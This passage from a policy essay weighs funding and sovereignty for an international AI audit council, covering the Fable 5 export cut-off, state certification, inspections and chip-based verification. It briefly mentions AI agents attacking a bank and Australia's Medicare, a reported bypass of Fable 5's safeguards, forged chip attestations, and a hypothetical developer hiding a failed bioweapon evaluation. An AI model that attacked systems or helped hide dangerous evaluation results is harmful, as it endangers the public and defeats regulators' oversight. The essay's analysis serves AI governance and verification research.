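On the UN's scale of contributions, the US would pay $3.7 million, China $3.4 million and Japan $1.2 million, while the poorest countries would pay $168 each. With eight developers, audit fees would average about $1.8 million per developer.

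This would be a small sum for the developers. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter was $16.96 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). OpenAI's was $10 billion, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). Four quarters at that level would bring the two companies a combined $107.8 billion. A levy on them alone would raise the $14.6 million at a rate of 0.0135%, or $135 per million dollars of revenue, and a rate of 0.029% would pay for the whole council. Including other developers would lower both rates, but their income from AI is harder to separate from their other business.

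The accounts also show why a levy should not be capped by profit. Anthropic reported a net loss of $104 billion on nine-month revenue of $33 billion, mostly because its convertible notes and similar liabilities had changed in value. Under a profit-based cap like the one on the EU's platform fees, it would have paid nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI also calculate revenue differently. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) reports that investors who applied Anthropic's method to OpenAI put its annual revenue rate at $70 billion, when the company's own figure was about $50 billion. A council that based its levy on the investors' figure would have overcharged OpenAI by about 40%.

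A fixed rate would also be unwise, because Anthropic's revenue will have grown about elevenfold in a year. The council should set the total it needs and divide it among the developers, so the rate will fall as their revenue grows.

A single fine could be worth far more than these amounts. The largest fine the EU could impose on Anthropic next year, about $1.5 billion, would fund the council for 48 years. New York's maximum fine for a first violation would fund it for 12 days. A 1% share of the EU fine would bring in $15 million, about half the council's annual budget.

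The worked budget puts penalty income at zero. If the founders had counted on fines for a third of the budget, or $10.5 million, a year without any would leave the council with no money for about 23 of its 70 staff. A year with a huge fine could also do damage, because finance ministers would cut their contributions in response, and the next year might bring no fine.

A reserve of six months' costs would be $15.7 million. Foundations could supply this at the start, since it would require only a one-off gift. A share of a later fine could refill it.

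### Losing the largest payer

The table compares three ways to raise the $31.4 million. The levy falls on Anthropic and OpenAI alone, the only two developers whose revenue is known with any precision. The last column assumes that six of the eight developers are American and that these six stop paying and cooperating when the US government leaves. The council would still need its secure site, but it would save $7.2 million on testers and computing, so its costs would fall to $24.2 million.

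| Funding | Largest payer | Income if that payer stops | Yearly shortfall if the US and its developers all leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government contributions only | US, $6.9 million | $24.5 million | None |
| Levy on revenue only | Anthropic, $19.8 million | $11.6 million | Up to $24.2 million |
| Contributions for the record and assessment, fees for audits | US, $3.7 million | $27.7 million | $7.4 million |

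The levy would be the most fragile part of the budget because it would depend heavily on one company. Even if the other six developers together earned as much from AI as Anthropic and OpenAI do combined, Anthropic would still pay nearly a third of the levy.

The mix of contributions and fees best withstands the loss of any one payer. If the US government stopped paying, the reserve could cover the gap for four years. Other members could instead close it by paying 28% more, which would raise Japan's bill from $1.2 million to $1.5 million. China would then supply about a quarter of the contributions unless members set a ceiling, as the UN does at 22%.

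A budget funded only by government contributions would hold up better if the US and its developers left together, because the council would lose its most expensive work along with its American money. But governments would be paying to audit some of the world's richest companies, and Washington could threaten to withhold 22% of the budget instead of 12%. With fees, American developers would also have a reason to keep paying after their government left, as long as members required an audit for models sold in their markets. To end those payments, the US government would have to order the developers to stop.

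So the mix seems the better choice, provided the council keeps its reserve. If Washington also pulled out its developers, the reserve would last about two years. In that time the remaining members could raise their contributions by a little over half, taking Japan's bill to about $1.8 million. The council would stay solvent but would audit only two of the eight developers.

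## Sovereignty, and what protecting it costs in knowledge

If the US took its developers out of the council, other governments could replace the money but not the information. Governments that keep outsiders away from their developers usually cite sovereignty, which can mean four different things. They may object to rules they never agreed to. They may accept the rules but refuse to let foreign inspectors onto their territory. They may worry less about the inspectors than about losing military or commercial secrets. Or they may fear relying on AI models that another state can switch off.

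A design that answers one objection can make another worse. If a council collected data directly from companies that rent out computing power, inspectors would not have to enter a country, but more secrets would leave it. A council might also reduce states' dependence on foreign governments and companies.

### What the law lets a state refuse

A council could not impose audits on a country that stayed outside its treaty. Article 2(7) of the UN Charter also forbids the UN to intervene in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council takes enforcement action. The US and China, which have the most important developers, could each veto any such action against themselves.

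What counts as domestic can change. In a 1923 dispute between Britain and France over nationality in Tunis and Morocco, the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of today's world court, held that whether a matter is purely domestic depends on the state's international obligations. By that reasoning, a country's rules for AI developers are its own affair until it joins a treaty about them. After that, the other members can complain if it breaks the treaty.

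A state can also join a treaty but exclude parts of it by entering a reservation, unless the treaty forbids this or the reservation would defeat the treaty's purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows no reservations to its main articles. But the American law implementing it lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, and stops inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. Domestic law could block inspections under an AI treaty in the same way, without any reservation.

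Members can also leave. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires three months' notice of withdrawal. North Korea announced its departure in January 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in October 2006. A developer could train and release a new model within three months, so an AI treaty would need a longer notice period or a rule that audits already under way must be completed.

A country's consent to join an AI council is less free if refusing would hurt its economy. If the council's members restricted trade with outsiders, a small country could fairly complain of pressure, even if nobody had broken the law.

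### Fable 5 and the off switch

The fear of depending on another state's models became concrete on 12 June 2026. That day, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company received an order to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. Fortune (2026) reported that the Commerce Department issued the order under export controls. It covered foreigners living in the US, including Anthropic's staff. The company could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

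The government lifted the order 18 days later, and users got Fable 5 back on 1 July. A group of American organisations had regained Mythos 5 several days earlier. TNW's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department acted after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The commitments listed in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) are all to the US government, and include earlier access to new models and computing power for official tests. Customers abroad had lost the same models, but their governments gained nothing comparable.

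Anthropic disputes that the order was necessary. The government had acted on the Amazon researchers' report about a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then tried the one attack in the report on eight other models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and says all of them could reproduce it. The company had an interest in that result. If Anthropic is right, the order kept foreigners from something they could get from a Chinese competitor.

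In February, American officials presented their exports as a way for partners to build "sovereign" AI, according to Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026). By June, partners could see that a letter from Washington was enough to cut off their access. Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* makes this point about Britain, but adds that Britain has similar powers over software under its Export Control Act of 2002. Any country that exports AI could do the same.

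At the Bridgetown summit, Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, was asked whether a developer should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government should be able to cut off the developer's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and said that the buyer's right to call a halt had to be a condition of sale, according to Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder*.

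Such a switch would stop a purchased system that misbehaved, but not an agent attacking from abroad, as OpenAI's did in Australia, because Barbados would never have bought that agent. It also would not have helped in June, when the seller's government did the switching off. Mottley has worried about that danger too. In July 2025 she told Caribbean leaders that the region must own its satellites so that nobody could withdraw them over a country's position on a distant war (Ferguson, *Mottley wants CARICOM to acquire independent satellites*, 2025).

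A ministry that cannot work without a model gains little from the right to turn it off. A Caribbean workshop described by IRCAI, an AI research centre in Slovenia under UNESCO's auspices, recommended that contracts cover continuity, moving data to another supplier, and leaving. A country could also run an open model on its own computers. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, points to Apertus, a Swiss model whose data and training method are public. It is much weaker than Fable 5, but no foreign government can switch off a copy that a country runs itself.

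A council could not have stopped Washington from issuing the order, but it might have made the cut-off less sudden. Anthropic admits that the industry has no agreed way to judge how serious a bypass is. It is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would rate a bypass on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. If states adopted a common scale, exporters could promise not to cut off foreign users without warning unless a bypass scored above a stated level.

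### Certifying states instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would mostly avoid sending inspectors or secrets across borders. It would write minimum standards with national regulators and certify states, which would regulate their own companies, though a poor state could ask it to monitor companies on its behalf.

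The proposed standards rest on three licences, which each state would issue itself. A developer would need the first for any model trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, and would have to submit its plans in advance, including the data and hardware. Companies that train large models would need the second, which would depend on their security and past conduct. Anyone running a data centre with more than about 1,000 advanced chips would need the third.

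These figures fit together fairly well. If a typical chip of 2023 managed about 5 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second during training, then 1,000 of them would reach the model threshold in:

10²⁴ / (1,000 × 5 × 10¹⁴) = 2 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 23 days

A data centre just too small to need a licence could still train such a model, but training would take more than three weeks. Today's faster chips would shorten that time, so the limits would need regular revision.

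Trade restrictions on uncertified states would make the certificate matter, as in Trager's later plan. In the stronger version of the 2023 design, a state that failed to enforce these restrictions would lose its own certificate, and with it access to the market. This would give each government a reason to punish cheats itself. Normally, a government harms its own interests by punishing a cheat, so it hopes that another will do it. Trager and colleagues accept that the arrangement could break down if a few of the largest markets left.

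The organisation would know each state's laws and how well its regulator enforced them, but not what any particular model could do. States with frontier developers would probably like this, since some countries are thought to have used the International Atomic Energy Agency to learn technological secrets, as Trager and colleagues note.

The closest working precedent is the Kimberley Process. Since 2003, its members have traded rough diamonds only with each other, to keep out stones that finance rebels. In 2004 it removed the Republic of Congo, which was exporting far more diamonds than it could account for. This discrepancy could be detected without catching any smugglers. An AI council could make a similar check on a state that imported 100,000 advanced chips and declared no large models.

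The Kimberley Process did badly in Zimbabwe, where soldiers killed more than 200 people when they took over the Marange diamond fields in 2008. It defined conflict diamonds as stones that finance rebels, so killings by a government's army did not count. After a pause, members approved exports from Marange in 2011. A state certified under AI standards could likewise meet them all while its developers did something harmful that the standards had not foreseen.

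### Checking the regulator's work

The UN's aviation agency, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), audits how well states oversee their airlines, airports and aircraft. It can demand information, publishes how far each state complies, and flags serious failures. It cannot ground a plane, but national regulators can, and the American FAA can also keep airlines from countries with poor oversight out of American airports.

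Thailand is an example of this working. In 2015 ICAO flagged the country for weak aviation oversight, so other countries learned of the problem without a crash having to expose it. Several Asian governments stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Thailand set up a new regulator and re-examined its airlines, and ICAO lifted the flag in 2017.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what such audits miss. ICAO had rated American oversight well above the world average. But Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement that two of its employees had deceived the FAA about new flight-control software. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. An audit of the regulator could have found that it relied too heavily on Boeing's word, but the auditors would not have seen what Boeing was hiding.

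The Financial Action Task Force uses peer review, in which officials from several countries assess another country and the members discuss the draft before publication. The assessors judge whether the country achieves 11 results, such as depriving criminals of their money. Assessors who do the same job at home know where a regulator is likely to cut corners. They may also be more lenient because they know their own country will be assessed in turn.

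Public listing can push even a rich country with many allies to act. The task force put Iceland on its grey list in October 2019, and Iceland fixed the faults and left the list a year later. But a 2014 review of Estonia by the task force's European affiliate did not uncover one of Europe's largest laundering scandals. About €200 billion, much of it suspicious, passed through the Estonian branch of Denmark's Danske Bank between 2007 and 2015. A manager at the branch had warned the bank's head office in December 2013, and journalists later made the affair public.

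### Letting inspectors in on limited terms

Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private factories as well as military sites. Where access is sensitive, the host may cover equipment, switch off computers and put away unrelated papers, and inspectors may pick rooms at random instead of seeing them all. If these limits leave a question unanswered, the host must try to answer it another way. Any member can also demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state, and the host can limit inspectors' access but can't refuse the inspection. No member demanded one in the convention's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accuser would be embarrassed and might face a challenge in return.

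Nuclear inspections have worked with limited access. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency that it had separated plutonium once, producing about 90 grams. The inspectors' samples showed that it had separated plutonium several times. North Korea then refused to let them see two waste sites and threatened to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but by then other governments knew that its declaration was false.

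The failure in Iraq was worse. In the 1980s inspectors regularly checked the declared material at its main nuclear centre and found it in order. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been working on a bomb in buildings they had not visited, some of them at the same site.

An AI council with managed access could read a developer's test records and run its own tests on the developer's premises, while the developer could keep its training methods hidden. The larger gap in the council's knowledge would be anything on computers that the developer or its government had not declared, because managed access helps only once inspectors know where to go.

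### Verification built into chips

Records made by chips could help the council decide where to look. A manufacturer can put a secret key inside a chip, and the chip can use it to sign a record of its work. Someone abroad can then check the record without visiting. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips should also save occasional snapshots of a model during training. An inspector could later rerun a small part of the training and see whether it matched the developer's account. Trager and colleagues recommend exploring a registry of chips with unique identity numbers, which would make such checks easier.

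No treaty has yet relied on chips in this way, so the best evidence comes from commercial products. Microsoft's Xbox One game console, released in 2013, resisted pirates for more than a decade, even though they owned the consoles and could take them apart. But in October 2025, American researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to steal keys from recent server processors. They could then forge the records meant to prove that Nvidia's AI chips were running securely. A government that wanted to cheat would have far more money, and unlimited time with its own chips.

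Even accurate chip records would show the council only how much computing took place and perhaps which program ran, not why a developer ran it or what the developer found. Older chips without the signing feature would leave no signed record, and neither would new ones from a manufacturer that refused to add it.

### Leaving military AI out

Trager and colleagues would exclude AI that a state builds under its direct authority for sensitive purposes such as defence and intelligence. They argue that private companies do most frontier development, that arms control would take much longer, and that civilian safety rules would influence armies anyway. The Bridgetown summit also set military AI aside, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

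Governments made the same bargain for aviation in 1944, when they excluded military aircraft from its founding convention. This helped rivals to take part. The Soviet Union joined in 1970, during the Cold War, without opening its air force to anyone. The resulting gap in knowledge proved deadly on 17 July 2014, when a missile brought down Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Ukraine had closed the airspace below 32,000 feet, and the plane was at 33,000. Airlines knew about the fighting, but not that a missile in the area could reach their planes.

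Civilian AI models are much harder to tell from military ones than airliners are from fighter jets, because a company can sell the same model to a bank and an army. Stauffacher adds that armies increasingly use commercial cloud services. He reports that data centres in the Gulf were attacked in June 2026 on the grounds that they supported one side's operations, and that the attacks disrupted banking and transport in countries outside the conflict. So a council that left out military AI would not know about models built for armies, and a government could hide a civilian model from it by signing a defence contract with the developer.

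Stauffacher would narrow the council's scope further. His binding rules would cover only models that were trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ calculations and showed abilities well beyond those of earlier models. States could regulate everything else as they liked. He compares this with the special rules for banks whose failure would endanger the world's financial system. Silicon Valley Bank was far too small for those rules, but when it collapsed in March 2023, the US government still had to guarantee its deposits and set up emergency lending for other banks. A small model trained on a stronger model's answers could likewise cause trouble despite being below the threshold.

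### A developer that hides a result

Suppose a developer in a certified state tests a new model on 40 tasks that measure how much it could help someone make a dangerous virus. The law forbids release if the model succeeds at more than five, and it succeeds at nine. A manager repeats the test with a tighter time limit, the model succeeds at three, and the company sends its regulator only the second result.

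| Design | What the council would see | Who would find the hidden result |
|---|---|---|
| Jurisdictional certification | The state's laws and its regulator's ability to enforce them | The national regulator, if it repeated the test |
| Audit of the state | A sample of the regulator's files | Probably nobody in time, though auditors might notice that the regulator never repeats tests |
| Peer review and listing | Interviews with officials and companies | An employee who spoke to a reviewer or a journalist |
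| Managed access | Test records, and the model itself on the developer's premises | Quite possibly the inspectors |
| Records from chips | Large training runs | Nobody, unless chips also recorded small jobs |
| Exclusion of military AI | Nothing, if the state called the project military | Nobody outside the state |

Inspectors would do better to repeat the test than to search the files. If the developer kept records of 60 tests and the inspectors opened 12 at random, they would have a 20% chance of finding the one that showed nine successes. If three of the 60 records came from the longer test, the chance of finding at least one of them would be 49%. Rerunning the 40 tasks with the normal time limit would probably produce about nine successes, even if the developer had deleted every record.

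The developer could still hand over a weakened copy of the model. A signed record from the chips could show whether the tested copy was the one customers were using. Chips that logged small jobs could also reveal that the developer had run the test twice and reported it once. But logging every small job would expose much more of the developer's work, so a state worried about secrets would probably refuse to allow it.

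Testers abroad could not easily fill the gap. Anyone with a subscription could try the same 40 tasks on the released model, but its filters would block most of the attempts, so a low score would show little about what the model could do without them. Under certification, the council would therefore depend almost entirely on the national regulator, as other countries depended on the FAA to certify the 737 MAX.

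### Where sovereignty and competence conflict

A council that respects a government's refusal to give it access will learn less, however skilled its staff. The loss of knowledge is large for audits, moderate for the incident record and very small for risk assessment.

The assessors work mainly from published research, which they can read without any state giving anything up. The largest gaps in their knowledge come from what developers keep secret, though a state that excludes military AI from the assessment creates another.

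A victim's government can report what happened on its own territory to the incident record without another state's consent. Once Australia knew about the Medicare break-in, it could have told a council without American approval. But when a near miss happens inside a laboratory, the developer's home state could decline to require a report or stop the report from going abroad.

The conflict between sovereignty and knowledge is sharpest when an audit finds nothing wrong, because other states can hardly check that finding without access to the model, which its home state can refuse. Developers sometimes matter more than governments, however. METR examined OpenAI and Anthropic by private agreement, and no treaty required either company to admit it. But such agreements last only as long as the home government tolerates them, as Britain's AI Security Institute found when Washington blocked its early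 access to American models.

A council that tested models would help a country with no testers exercise its sovereignty. Barbados, for example, is legally free to ban any model, but that freedom is of little use if it can't tell which models are dangerous. According to Noroeste, Guterres said at Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at July's Global Dialogue had never before taken part in any discussion of AI. Many of them probably have more to gain from a council's knowledge than to lose from its inspections.

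Planted results, like the planted weaknesses that would test national institutes, could show how much knowledge would be lost under each design. A willing developer would hide 20 dangerous results, one at a time, among its records, and three teams would search for each. One team would get only what a national regulator would normally hold, another would get managed access, and the third would get the access of an employee. If the regulator's files led to three of the 20 and managed access to 16, states would know that keeping inspectors out meant missing many dangerous results. If the counts were 14 and 16, the difference could easily be chance, and certification would appear to keep inspectors out with little loss of knowledge. At six person-weeks for each search, as in METR's study of OpenAI, the 60 searches would take 360 person-weeks and cost about $2.5 million.

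States could also test whether inspections leak secrets. A developer could put distinctive false details, such as an invented training technique, in the files it showed inspectors and watch for them at rival companies. If none turned up after several years of inspections, governments would have less reason to refuse access for fear of leaks. If one did, the developer would know which inspection it came from, and the council would have to find out who had leaked it.
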